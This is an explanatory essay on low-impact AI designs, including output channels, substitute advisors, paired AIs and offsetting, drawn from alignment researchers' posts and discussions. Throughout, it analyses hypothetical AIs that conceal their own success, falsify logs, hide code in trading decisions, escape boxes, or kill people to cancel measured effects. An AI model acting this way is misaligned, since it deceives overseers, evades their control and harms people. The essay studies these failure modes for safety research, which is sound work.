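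If the AI supplies the coordinates, Earth stays habitable, and if it doesn't, the comet strikes, so P could easily tell from the slice which happened. A less dramatic question would still cause trouble, because after one correct answer people would build AI laboratories that would still be standing fifty years later.

### The same message from a noisy gas

Armstrong's remedy is an output channel, a designated route through which the AI may affect the world without penalty. Call the message on this channel O. He adds O to what P knows on both sides of the comparison:

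P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,O,B)

P now has the message, and the ratio measures whether the rest of the slice contains further evidence that the AI ran. The comet's destruction follows from the coordinates, so it adds none, but an army of robots that the AI also built would add some.

The denominator looks odd, since an AI that never came on cannot have sent a message. Armstrong's solution is to connect the output wire to an excited, noisy gas if the start signal fails. Random fluctuations in the gas then produce the output, which has an extremely small chance of being the right coordinates. One reader calculated that a random process would produce a given 100-byte message about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts. As with ¬X, the rarity makes no difference, because the ratio covers only the cases in which the message appeared.

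In those rare cases, people receive the coordinates, fire the laser and see that the comet has gone. They conclude that the AI saved them and hurry to build more. They are wrong about what happened in the room, but they act as they would if they were right, so their reaction appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. In the funding example, officials would assign a probability of 0.9 to the AI working and the probability of funding would be 0.46 in either case, so the AI gains nothing by hiding a success that people would have credited to it anyway.

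The researcher Daniel Dewey found a flaw in this. Someone who learned that the start signal had failed but that a coherent message had still come out would suppose that the AI had come on in some other way, perhaps because of a cosmic ray, rather than that a gas had typed the message. If the chance of such an accident were only 1 in 10³⁰ (an invented figure), it would still be about 10²¹¹ times as likely as the gas typing a 100-byte message. The ratio's denominator would then describe a world in which the AI is running. An AI that planned to take over the world would expect the accidentally started AI to do the same, so the two futures would look alike, the ratio would be close to 1, and the measure would barely penalize the takeover.

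Armstrong therefore replaced O in the bottom line with Õ, which stands for the same message with the gas specified as its source:

P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

Given ¬X and Õ, the AI was almost certainly never on. Armstrong thought the requirement was feasible because P and P′ both understand physics. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same idea to their list of variables:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X,O) − P(V_w|¬X,O)|

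They mention an alternative system that produces a random message, but their formula has plain O on both sides, so anyone who uses it has to add Dewey's correction.

Even with Õ, the AI has to imagine a strange world. The reader who calculated the odds pointed out that a gas might type a message for a systematic reason. Aliens who can control chaos might have done it as a prank, or the AI might be living in a simulation. Both ideas are absurd, but neither is as improbable as 1 in 10²⁴¹. An AI that compares itself with a world run by pranksters might not behave safely in the real one. The reader suggested either ruling out any systematic cause, though they didn't know how to write that down, or breaking a long answer into many questions that each need a single bit. A random process gets one bit right half the time, so the AI wouldn't need aliens to explain a correct answer.

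### What people learn besides the message

The channel carries the coordinates and the confirmation that the AI works, which people get from seeing that the planet isn't dead. Conditioning on O deals with both, but only if people can't find out about the AI any other way.

Suppose officials can hear whether the machine in the room is running. If it hums, they become certain that the AI works. If it is silent and the coordinates come out anyway, they give a probability of 0.5 that the AI works. The probability of funding is then 0.5 under X and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 under ¬X. This difference of 0.2 counts against the AI even though the message is exempt, so the AI has a reason to muffle the fan.

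This issue came up when a reader asked Armstrong what would happen if people built a second AI within the fifty years. He answered that it makes no difference if they would have built it anyway. If they build it because the first one worked, the designers must make sure that people learn of the success only from O. For the comet, he would define O as the output of one particular wire and make sure nobody got useful information any other way ("so no peeking!"). That condition is hard to meet for a machine that has just saved the world. Under ¬X, somebody would have to leave the room unopened for fifty years and resist trying the start signal again.

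The designers could instead add more to O. If it were safe to film the AI at work, Armstrong wrote, they could include the camera feed, although the AI would not be supposed to send anything through it. With good enough physics models, they could even have a person watch and treat the signals in that person's optic nerve as output. The comparison would then be with a world in which noise had produced the same pictures or nerve signals, and P would look for evidence beyond what the observer had seen, so the AI would have no reason to hide from the camera.

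Armstrong warned that filming the AI is not safe. The AI no longer has to conceal anything the designers add to the channel, but it may also use that information to influence people without penalty. A camera feed allows much more influence than a pair of coordinates, because an AI that knows about the camera can choose its behavior to affect whoever is watching.

Armstrong also considered applying a reduced penalty to effects through O instead of none. This would discourage the AI from doing more through the message than the task needs. It would also restore part of the penalty for existence information, since the rush to build more AIs is an effect of O. The designers would have to find a second weight, low enough to permit the rescue of the planet and high enough to rule out most other effects of that size. He put the idea off until he was convinced the basic design worked.

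### A dangerous answer

Armstrong called the result a "no back channels for action" AI and did not claim that its overall impact was low. The penalty does not cover the message itself. When a reader proposed subtle ways of exploiting this, he replied that the AI didn't need subtlety and "could just take over in the traditional way". He claimed that the output channel is the only unsafe part of the system and that designers have to control it by other means.

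Readers of the post suggested many ways an AI might use the wire. It could aim the laser so that a fragment of the comet destroyed a particular city, or hide a message for a much later AI. Armstrong didn't see how destroying a city would help an AI that wants to save humans. The reply was that some people can argue lucidly that destroying one city would benefit humanity overall.

Another reader asked what the design added to an ordinary sealed computer with one output. Armstrong admitted that for the moment there was little difference, though he described his box as "epistemic" and the usual kind as physical. A third participant defended the design, arguing that sealed computers leak sound and electromagnetic waves, and that a cleverer AI is better at escaping from a box but also better at leaving no trace if that is what it wants. This is a good argument for every route except the one channel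 through which the AI is allowed to leave a trace.

The natural precaution is to keep the message small. Coordinates need only a few digits, and the designers can reject anything else, but the reader who raised the forty-nine years warned that an AI might encode a second message in the control signal. The same reader thought choosing the permitted range of O could be as hard as building an AI. If the range is too narrow to help, the comet destroys everything, including all evidence of the AI, and the ratio is a perfect 1. A range that is too wide lets the AI pursue its goal through O without limit. A question such as how to build a moon laser within twelve months may have no safe range.

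### Two AIs with half an answer each

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a way to save the planet while still applying the impact penalty to the AI's message. An asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to aim at it. Event X switches on one AI, Alice, and event Y switches on another, Bob. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact, but only in worlds where Bob is off. Bob has the same goal for the y-coordinate in worlds where Alice is off.

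If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing and Alice can supply it with little penalty. Bob reasons in the same way. In fact both are on, so the laser gets both coordinates and the asteroid misses Earth. If Alice tried to escape, or to slip something dangerous into its coordinate, the penalty would count the impact this had in the worlds where Bob is off.

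Alice doesn't have to believe that Bob is off. *Utility vs Probability*, another post by Armstrong, shows that changing how much an AI cares about an outcome can have the same effect on its choices as changing how likely it thinks the outcome is. Suppose Alice is choosing between two actions. Let D₁ be the advantage of the first over the second if Bob is on, and D₀ its advantage if Bob is off. The expected advantage is

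P(Y) × D₁ + P(¬Y) × D₀

If the designers fix Alice's score at a constant whenever Bob is on, D₁ is 0 and only the second term remains. The sign of that term is the same whether P(¬Y) is one half or one in a billion, so Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still choose as if Bob were off. The post recommends this over giving an AI false beliefs, which may not be stable. The designers need to take extra care if Alice can affect whether Bob comes on, because Alice may then prefer Bob to be on or to be off.

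The design also removes most of the existence information. People celebrate a rescue only when both AIs are on, and neither AI counts that case. In the worlds that Alice does count, people could still compare its coordinate with the asteroid's path and see that it was right, but after an impact they would probably have more urgent concerns. The impact also distorts the penalty. If it would destroy civilisation, a plan that does harm only afterwards makes little difference in the worlds that Alice counts, so it adds little to the penalty. In the real world, the laser hits the asteroid, civilisation survives, and the plan can still do its harm.

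Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), doubted that even one coordinate is safe. She argued that if people had a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could get the answer from a safe machine that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct x coordinate" might exploit an unintended way of influencing the world. Another commenter replied that the asteroid was only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs can limit their impact. That is a fair account of the example's purpose, but it does not address Kosoy's second point. The guarantee that Alice's number is harmless depends on Alice's own forecast of its effects.

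The arrangement breaks down if Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around and see each other. Each must then act as if the other were off, even while watching it work, and will need complicated explanations for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the behaviour of such robots to become undefined, and doubt that they would keep aiming the laser.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting each AI write the code for a subagent that carries general ideas of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", into situations where the other AI is clearly on. The subagent must not conclude that these ideas also forbid supplying the other coordinate. A worse difficulty is that a rule can be harmless if the other AI is off and disastrous if it is on, such as a rule that starts a nuclear war only in the second case. Alice's penalty would not count the war, because it covers only the worlds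 in which Bob is off. People can see that such a rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein knew of no easy way to define "artificial" so that an AI would exclude it.

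## A stock tip that a chatbot could have given: making success uninformative

The comet's coordinates would reveal that the AI was on because nothing else in the room could have produced them. Armstrong and Levinstein propose removing this clue by adding a second source of messages to the box. The AI writes the message if the start signal gets through (X), and a substitute writes one if the signal fails (¬X). A coherent message comes out in both cases, so its arrival no longer shows that the AI was on.

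The substitute could be a person, a whole brain emulation (a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular human brain), a less intelligent program, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. A chatbot is easier to arrange than a person, who would have to keep quiet afterwards, since anyone who left the box and claimed to have written the message would reveal ¬X. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest somebody about to die or "sworn to eternal silence".

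### Why the AI would copy its substitute

Suppose the owners want a stock tip and the substitute picks one of a thousand stocks at random. The AI has worked out that number 417 is the best buy. If it always recommends 417, the probability of that tip is 1 under X and 0.001 under ¬X. Any variable on the list that depends on which stock the owners buy will differ between the two cases. The AI can remove the difference only by choosing at random too, which makes its advice worthless. If the substitute is a chatbot instead, the AI has to copy the chatbot's mistakes to remove the difference.

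Armstrong and Levinstein accept that low impact now motivates the AI only to imitate the substitute perfectly. With a smaller weight μ, the AI might give better advice and incur some penalty, but the designers would again need a weight that nobody knows how to set.

The substitute also hides only part of the existence information. Outsiders can't tell from the message that the AI is on or that it did something, but they can still learn that it did well. If the tip makes the owners rich, outsiders will suspect that it didn't come from the chatbot.

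### Waiting a year for the announcement

Armstrong and Levinstein's repair is to wait for the result. If the owners' fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good. Call this announcement A. It takes the place that the message O had in the comet design:

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X,A) − P(V_w|¬X,A)|

Both probabilities now describe worlds in which the owners got rich and said so. Under X they had the AI's help, and under ¬X they were lucky. The AI incurs no penalty for consequences that a lucky tip would also have had, such as the owners buying a yacht. But if it hid instructions for a takeover in its advice, it would be penalized, because the takeover would happen under X and almost never under ¬X. The comet design would not have penalized this, because it exempted everything the message caused.

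Because R takes A as given on both sides, the AI can make A more likely without raising R. Armstrong and Levinstein call it a "probability pump", meaning that it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway.

They condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. Telling an AI to make A happen would be very dangerous, since it could forge the announcement. Here, a forgery would raise R, because under ¬X people make the announcement when they really are rich, and a world with a forged announcement and no fortune would look different.

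### One stock in a thousand

For the thousand stocks, let A be the announcement that the recommended stock outperformed all the others. A random pick achieves this one time in a thousand, so P(A|¬X) = 1/1000. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's pick wins half the time, so P(A|X) = 0.5. An outsider who knows about the box, but gives the AI only a 1 per cent chance of being on, then hears A. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's new probability that the AI was on is

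(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

One successful tip has taken the outsider from 1 per cent to about 83 per cent, which is a lot of existence information. We can see its effect on the penalty using the earlier example of officials who fund a new AI programme with probability 0.5 if they are sure that the AI works and 0.1 if they are sure that it doesn't. Suppose they also start at 1 per cent, and treat a working AI and an AI that was on as the same thing. After A, the probability of funding is 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1, or about 0.43. If the stock fails to win, the probability stays at about 0.10.

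Without the repair, the AI's tip leads to funding with probability 0.27 (an average of 0.43 and 0.10). Under ¬X the probability is 0.10, because a random tip almost never wins, so R is about 0.17. With the repair, R compares only worlds in which A occurs. The officials then hear the same announcement under both X and ¬X, reach 83 per cent and fund the programme with probability 0.43. R is therefore 0, and as with the comet, the AI gains nothing by hiding its success.

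The outsider's starting point doesn't matter, as long as it is the same in both cases. An outsider who began at 10 per cent would end at about 98 per cent whether or not the AI was on.

The announcement must name the stock. Suppose the AI gives 417 an even chance of winning, and the announcement says only that the tip won. Under X, the tip was 417, so A means that 417 came first. Under ¬X, a winning random tip is 417 only half the time. The closing prices on the list would then differ between X and ¬X, and the AI would incur a penalty for choosing well. If A names 417, that stock came first under both X and ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein's verbal description compares worlds with the same advice, although they speak of conditioning on A "instead of O".

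Naming the stock also cancels the other consequences of recommending 417. If buying 417 would set off a market crash, the crash happens on both sides of the comparison and isn't penalized. The designers therefore need a list on which every answer is safe. They also need a penalty for the case where the tip fails, since R as written leaves out those worlds and would allow a plan that does harm only if the stock loses. A second comparison, conditional on A not occurring, would cover this case without bringing back existence information, because people react to a failed tip in the same way whoever gave it.

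### From a human advisor to the luckiest chatbot

The scheme began with a human substitute for the AI. *The AI, the best human advisor* (Armstrong, 2015) asks for advice that will earn ten million dollars within a year. A whole brain emulation given three weeks of subjective time to think has perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, while the AI is almost certain to succeed. The penalty takes the owners' wealth as given and counts any further evidence that the AI was on. Armstrong wanted the AI to find a message that would make the owners rich and that the emulation would have had at least a 0.01 per cent chance of sending. He hoped this would yield the best advice a human could ever give.

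He also wanted to avoid conditioning on events with a probability below about 1 in 10,000, because below that "odd events start happening". A limit of this kind has a simple mathematical basis. If the substitute succeeds one time in a thousand, any particular message can be at most a thousand times more common among its successes than among all its attempts. A dangerous message that it would send once in a billion attempts could therefore make up at most one in a million of its successes. If it succeeded only once in a billion attempts, every success might come from that message.

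One reader of *The AI, the best human advisor* saw the 0.1 per cent as a setting that trades usefulness against risk. Lowering it allows better advice but also stranger advice, such as a strategy that profits from a market crash it has caused. Another reader asked why the emulation would be safe, since a human mind may also have bad goals. Armstrong answered that a human with three weeks is unlikely to write a single message that starts a takeover of the universe. This is a reasonable defence against takeover, but it does not rule out advice that causes a market crash.

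By October of that year, Armstrong had decided that the emulation was unnecessary. Its only role, according to *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, 2015), was to make the output something that a source other than the AI could credibly have produced. A chatbot with a large collection of human responses could do this for short answers, perhaps after training on financial news. The AI would then act as the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human advisor, and the designers could calculate the odds more precisely. The same post introduced the random stock picker, which has the advantage of an exact base rate. Armstrong added that online users could submit the answers and the AI could choose the best, with a random draw replacing its choice under ¬X. It would then be harder to guarantee that the list is safe, since any user could submit a dangerous answer.

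Christiano suggested a more direct scheme in a comment on the post. In 1 per cent of cases, nobody runs the AI, and in another 1 per cent, people run it and shred its output. A penalty applies if a hypothetical observer could distinguish these two cases. In a further 2 per cent, a human produces a similar output, an evaluator sees either the human's or the AI's, and people then shred both outputs. A second penalty applies if the evaluator could tell which of the two produced the output. In the remaining 96 per cent, people use the AI's answer as intended.

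Neither penalty takes that 96 per cent into account, so the AI isn't penalised for the excitement that follows a real success. The design doesn't require an announcement, or anyone to die or keep silent. But it only requires the AI to resemble a human, so it lacks the feature that made the stock tip valuable. Christiano was also not optimistic about using such methods to prevent side effects.

### Telling the two apart

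Real companies already put different models behind one outlet. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that might advertise one language model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. They trained classifiers to tell several models' text from that of compressed copies, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. But in earlier work they cite, the same kind of classifier identified text from different models with about 98 per cent accuracy. An AI that answered in its own style would therefore be easy to tell from a chatbot, and it would have to copy the chatbot's style to keep R low. It would not need to do this if it gave only the name of a stock, which has no style.

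Longer use reveals more about which model is answering. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for detecting providers that use another model for some of their answers. It counts responses that would be very surprising if the advertised model had written them. When a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, the test caught the provider at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. But one older model went undetected in ordinary use even after 400 requests. The test also requires running a copy of the advertised model locally. Outsiders would not have a copy of a secret AI, though they might have one of the chatbot.

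Correct answers are stronger evidence than style that the AI was on. A random picker wins twice in a row once in a million attempts, far below Armstrong's limit of 1 in 10,000. The subtraction still works in theory, because people who see two wins under ¬X will be almost certain that the AI was on. But Dewey's objection to the noisy gas applies too. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance (an invented figure) that somebody who knew the winners had rigged the picker, rigging is about ten times as likely an explanation as two lucky draws. The designers would have to specify that the picker was random.

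Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem with repetition in reply to Armstrong. Suppose that every minute the AI or the human decides whether to trade a stock, and another computer records a 1 for a trade and a 0 for no trade. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. Each decision alone is one a human might make about half the time, but the AI could choose the sequence so that it spells out the code of a dangerous AI. Taylor concluded that a very cautious owner might be able to use the scheme to get rich only once. Armstrong said he knew of many fixes but called them "kludges", and said he would look for a principled one.

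Taylor was then developing a related design, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted range of actions instead of taking the best one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it in *New paper* (2015), which uses the example of an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

### Work that no substitute could do

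A cure that no laboratory has been able to find is much harder to disguise than a stock tip. The chance that a chatbot would produce it is too small to estimate, and in the few ¬X worlds where a cure does appear, it probably came from something other than the chatbot.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines the same difficulty in systems that predict what text would appear under given conditions. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from an AI. Asking a predictive system for work beyond human ability can therefore lead it to predict the output of another AI, possibly a malign one. The paper argues that a condition becomes unsafe once it is less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence that could have faked it. One of its suggested responses is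 to "ask for less" by requesting only work that humans could plausibly produce.

For the box, this limit permits the stock tip but excludes the cure. A more capable substitute would loosen the limit, since a modern language model could plausibly give many answers that a 2015 chatbot could not. The designers would then need to know that the substitute itself was harmless.

### When somebody opens the box

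The cancellation fails if people can learn some other way whether the AI was on, as with the humming machine in the comet design. If an inspector publishes the machine's logs after the announcement, R rises from 0 to 0.4 in the funding example, and the AI has a reason to falsify the logs.

The scheme rarely leaves anyone with a false belief, because X is almost certain and a lucky tip under ¬X is very rare, but it does take away people's means of checking. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that could prove which model had answered a request, and customers have good reason to want such proof. The owners of a low-impact agent have even better reason to want it if they are testing an AI of uncertain ability, but the design works only if they never get it.

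## An answered question and a cured patient: effects people are meant to notice

The stock tip works because a chatbot could have been right by luck. Nobody could pass off a cure for cancer as luck, and the people who asked for it want patients, doctors and other laboratories to notice it and act on it. An impact penalty for such work has to allow those reactions without also allowing whatever else the AI causes. In 2012, readers discussing *The mathematics of reduced impact* found that even a one-word answer raises this difficulty.

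### A refusal that gives the answer away

Yudkowsky imagined an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which is penalized for changing the world. It prints "yes". Seeing the word makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel this change, the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano replied that one sneeze among so many other accidents doesn't change the forecast of a hurricane, so the oracle has nothing to cancel.

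A participant called wedrifid then replaced the sneeze with effects that an oracle could foresee. Researchers ask whether a certain computer program ever halts, and the oracle may answer only yes or no. Anyone who knows that the program halts has in effect proved a theorem, since the program might, for example, search for a proof and stop when it finds one. The oracle works out that the program halts. It also works out something the researchers don't know, that the theorem is a missing step towards a discovery in applied physics, which would lead to a new way of producing energy. Using its knowledge of psychology and economics, it can foresee a few directions that society might then take, all of which count as large changes.

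Answering "yes" therefore has a large penalty. But wedrifid's oracle reasons that refusing is probably worse, because a refusal "indicates how significant the answer is" and the researchers would want to know what was so important about the program. A false "no" would fail the goal and might send them in another direction. The story ends with "BOOM!" after the oracle decides that it must minimise the change.

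The explosion is an example of offsetting, which means acting to cancel the effects of an earlier action so that the measured impact falls. The oracle can earn u by answering and then lower R by making sure nobody uses the answer. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and thought that one predictable effect of this kind was enough to defeat the proposal. He would have used a smaller example, in which the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the oracle goes to great lengths to get them back together.

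One reply in the discussion defended refusing to answer. Armstrong's design compares the actual world with one in which a random event blanks the output. If the oracle chooses to print nothing and people burn every record of its reasoning, they see exactly what they would have seen after the random event. They react the same way, so the refusal has no penalty.

That is right about the penalty, but people can still learn a lot from the refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one question in a hundred has an answer important enough for the oracle to refuse, and that a fault blanks one output in a thousand. Out of 100,000 questions, the oracle refuses 1,000 and the fault blanks about 99 of the others. A researcher who knows this and sees a blank can be about 91 per cent sure that the answer matters. The researcher would think the same after a real fault, so R does not count the inference.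 If the fault were rarer, each refusal would be stronger evidence that the answer matters, though R would stay the same.

Letting the oracle refuse without penalty doesn't remove its reason to offset the effects of answering either. As with the paperclip in the sealed box, the oracle does better than refusing if it can answer and then obstruct the physicists quietly enough.

Armstrong expected an AI that could foresee such effects to do nothing. In his example, a company that makes safe AI will publish the results of its first test just before selling shares to the public. If the AI can predict what a success would do to the Dow Jones index, it outputs nothing. To let the AI act, he suggested measuring things that small events disturb only unpredictably, such as the volatility of the index instead of its level. This would solve the problem for small events such as a sneeze. It is less promising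 for news of a working AI, which pushes many investors in the same direction at once and may well change the volatility too.

### Measuring for one hour

The impact measure for the 2013 antimatter box excluded the first two hours and counted everything afterwards. Christiano had already suggested the opposite in the 2012 discussion. His AI sits in a well-insulated box with a goal and one storage slot for its answer, and a random event determines whether its actions have any effect. R is the difference the AI makes outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, people shred everything in the box except the slot. When the hour is over, they remove the slot and read the answer.

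The new energy technology and any rush to build more oracles would come much later. R counts neither, so the AI has no reason to refuse the question or to interfere with anyone who uses the answer.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's design amounted to more than three ordinary precautions: giving the AI a goal that ignores everything after the next hour, limiting its output to a fixed number of bits, and blowing up the rest of the computer. He wanted an example where these precautions would fail and the design would succeed. As far as he could tell, none of the safety came from an impact measure.

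Christiano did give a case where the penalty adds something to a deadline. Suppose the AI's goal is to make a certain reward signal as likely as possible within the hour. With only a deadline, it might break out and kill everyone to secure the signal. The penalty would count those effects, and Christiano called his design a formalisation of "stay in the box". This is a fair answer for violence during the hour, but Yudkowsky's point about existence information stands. The penalty misses people's reactions only because they come late, and it would miss late harm for the same reason. Christiano conceded that good hardware containment would bring similar gains, and said he had argued at such length only to show that butterfly effects were not a fatal objection.

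He was also very skeptical that anyone could stop the AI from choosing its answer maliciously. The AI might send out "minions" to lie in wait until the hour had passed, although he thought they would struggle to leave the box without causing a predictable disturbance outside. Another participant was willing to switch on such an oracle only if almost nobody else could read its answers, because people with a superintelligence's knowledge might be as dangerous as an escaped AI.

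The design suits tasks whose output fits in a storage slot. An AI could write down a drug's formula this way, but it could not give the drug to a patient and monitor her for months. The measurement would have to last as long as the treatment, and by then her doctors would have noticed that she was getting better.

### The same answer from a trivial program

Another suggestion in the discussion still considered long-term effects but changed the baseline. The AI imagines that its designers replaced it with a program that runs a billion instructions that do nothing and then prints the same answer. It predicts how the world would go in that case and under its own strategy, and minimises the difference.

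With this baseline, "yes" leads to the theorem and the energy technology on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel. Sabotaging the physicists to offset these effects would happen on only one side, so the AI is now penalized for offsetting. A refusal also cancels, because the trivial program would print nothing. Armstrong's later output channel has much the same effect, but it relies on a noisy gas typing the answer by chance, while here the designers stipulate a program that prints it. Using this program as the baseline requires the AI to reason about a replacement that never happened, which Armstrong's chance event was meant to avoid.

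As with the output channel, the penalty doesn't count harm caused by the answer itself. A one-word answer offers little opportunity for such harm, though a "yes" or "no" may still decide whether the world gets a new source of energy.

No trivial program can cure a patient, and a world in which every tumour disappeared by itself is too improbable to serve as the baseline instead.

### Keeping the death rate where it was

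Armstrong and Levinstein observe that "Cure this person's cancer" is a poor goal by itself because it is compatible with killing the person. The impact penalty should rule that out. But in his Arbital entry on low impact, Yudkowsky describes how the penalty could itself give an AI a reason to kill. Curing cancer lowers the global death rate, and an AI that tracks this rate could restore it by killing a corresponding number of people. An AI that has painted every car pink could likewise reduce its measured impact by interfering with people's eyesight. An AI with a still larger task, such as making the world safer from other AIs, might choose the method least likely to work.

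To see how strong the incentive is, suppose that 60 million people die each year, 10 million of them from cancer, and that the AI can forecast the total closely. If it cures cancer, its forecast centres on 50 million deaths instead of 60 million. The two forecasts hardly overlap, so under the version of R that adds up the gaps, the penalty is near its maximum of 2. If the AI then kills 10 million people, the forecasts match again and this part of the penalty falls to almost nothing.

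The designers could add more variables, such as causes of death, ages and hospital incomes, so that killing people at random would show up in the figures. To match all these variables, the AI would have to kill people of the right ages with something that looked like cancer, and the easiest way to do that may be to bring the disease back. If u checks only once whether the patient is well, the AI can cure her, get its score and then make her ill again.

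Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the goal could prevent this kind of offsetting. In her view, the goal should describe what to achieve and the penalty what to avoid, so if the result is supposed to last, the AI should earn reward for as long as it does. For the cancer patient, the AI would earn reward for every day she stays well, which removes its reason to make her ill again. But this would not protect the strangers whose deaths would balance the statistics, or stop the AI from keeping her recovery secret.

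The host, Daniel Filan, argued that people want a cure because of what the survivors will go on to do, and that a goal listing all those good consequences would be extremely hard to write. He added that an AI might produce something that technically met the request but that nobody could use. Krakovna agreed that the good effects of success are difficult to separate from side effects. She called this an open problem and said she had no good answer.

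Banning all offsetting would be a mistake, because some of it is welcome. An AI that builds a nuclear power plant should clean up the plant's pollution. Cleaning up lowers R in the same way as killing people to restore the death rate, so the formula can't be used to tell them apart. Krakovna mentioned resetting the baseline once the AI has finished its task, though she found this "a bit hacky". The new baseline would include the cured patient, so the AI would gain nothing by undoing the cure. But the baseline would also include the power plant and whatever was already leaking from it, so the AI would lose its reason to clean up.

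### Pink paint that copies itself

Designers might instead exempt everything that follows from the task's success. If the task is to paint cars pink, people may notice, complain or enjoy the colour, and none of this counts as impact. Arbital objects that the AI might paint the cars with tiny pink machines that keep copying themselves after the job is done. The copying also follows from the cars being painted, so it would be exempt, as would the effects of a cancer cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere.

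Anyone can tell that a patient noticing she is well is acceptable and that losing the biosphere is not. But a designer who could give an AI this distinction would already have taught it which changes are bad. Low impact was attractive because it seemed to make that teaching unnecessary.

Yudkowsky tentatively suggests distinguishing the consequences that most ways of doing a task share from the unusual ones, without reference to good or bad. Most ways of painting cars pink lead to people seeing pink cars, but only a few lead to machines that replicate and eat bystanders. The penalty could therefore allow the shared consequences and count the unusual ones.

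This handles concealment fairly well. Most ways of painting a car don't involve tampering with the owner's eyes, so tampering would count as an unusual consequence. Whether news of the AI's existence counts depends on what "ways" means. If it means all the ways anyone might cure cancer, few involve an AI, so the news that an AI had done it would be unusual and would count. If it means the plans open to this particular AI, nearly all of them end with somebody learning that the AI worked, so the news would be exempt. Designers who want the AI to work openly need the second meaning. Yudkowsky distinguishes news of an AI's existence from news of its effects. Even if an AI should conceal its existence, he finds it hard to see why anyone would want the events it causes to go unnoticed.

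The word "most" is harder to define. A brush can be used in a limited number of ways, but a self-copying machine with a million parts has an astronomical number of possible designs. If every design counts once, plans that use self-copying machines could be the majority. To avoid this, the designers would have to give more weight to simple or familiar plans, and which plans are familiar depends on how people already prefer to paint cars.

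Yudkowsky himself raises a doubt about the test, using the example of an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant. The plant's operators would want the AI to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, not to release the amount typical of a shutdown. But if most shutdown methods leak a little, the test allows a small leak. Read strictly, it would even penalise a shutdown for being unusually clean. He leaves open whether a better version exists, and so far only examples support the test.

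### Whether a measure can do without human values

Krakovna told Filan that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value, a point she credited to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Filan had asked about a butterfly's wingbeat, which may change all the weather a year later but should not count as a side effect, and about deliberately steering a hurricane into a city, which should. Krakovna added an example of Armstrong's, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it. In it, a robot on its way past a swimming pool knocks a bucket of water into the pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and the robot can't tell that from the size of the splash.

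In Shah's more general account of the conflict, people want a measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe, and still lets the AI do something useful. He expects a strong trade-off between the first two aims and the third. A measure that has no information about what people value can prevent unknown catastrophes only by discouraging large changes in general, so it would also discourage curing cancer.

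Turner once listed independence from human values among the requirements for an impact measure, and he had a good reason. The measure is supposed to help if an attempt to teach an AI human values fails, and if it relies on the same teaching, both may fail together. In a later comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019), Turner wrote that his list should no longer be the guide, although he thought Shah's three aims were about right.

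Krakovna would include human preferences in the impact measure, either through the choice of what to measure or through the weight given to each option the AI might remove. This raises the question of why a separate measure is needed. A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argues that splitting a hard problem in two helps only if neither part depends on the other, and doubts that low impact can be separated from the rest of alignment in this way. Krakovna tentatively replies that an explicit penalty would at least be easier to inspect than a single learned goal that combines everything.

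Krakovna and Shah have the stronger argument about existence information. When a cure succeeds and other laboratories hurry to copy the AI behind it, patients may be delighted, while a government that fears an arms race may be appalled. We can't tell who is right from how large or how typical the rush is.

A value-neutral measure does suit one situation, which an argument on TurnTrout, Turner's website, describes as coherent but quite unlikely. A society could build an AI able to transform the world quickly, has decided not to, and mainly worries about doing so by accident. There, news that such an AI works could itself be the accident, so a penalty for spreading it would make sense.

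### Permitted effects and questions for the operators

Arbital describes two ways to use an impact measure if separating welcome from unwelcome effects does turn out to require human values. In the first, the designers list the permitted effects of each task by hand. A cancer cure, for example, would be allowed to make patients notice that they feel healthier, and to leave more people alive and using more resources. The AI then minimises all other effects. The hope is that an ordinary task has only a few good consequences to list.

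Such a list has to name causes as well as variables. If the designers permit the cure by removing yearly deaths from the penalty, they also remove one of the variables that would have registered a massacre. They have to permit "fewer deaths because the cure works" instead, and the AI has to trace which deaths those are. The list would also have to include the effects of existence information. Arbital's examples include healthier patients but not investors who want to buy the AI. If nobody permits that reaction, the AI still has a reason to prevent it. Arbital adds that the AI must not want its programmers to permit more effects, or it may look for harmful ones that they would approve by mistake.

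The second way is to have the AI report before it acts. The measure sorts a plan's foreseeable effects by size, and the AI asks its operators about the large ones. The operators judge which effects are good and which are bad, so the report only has to include every effect that people would consider large.

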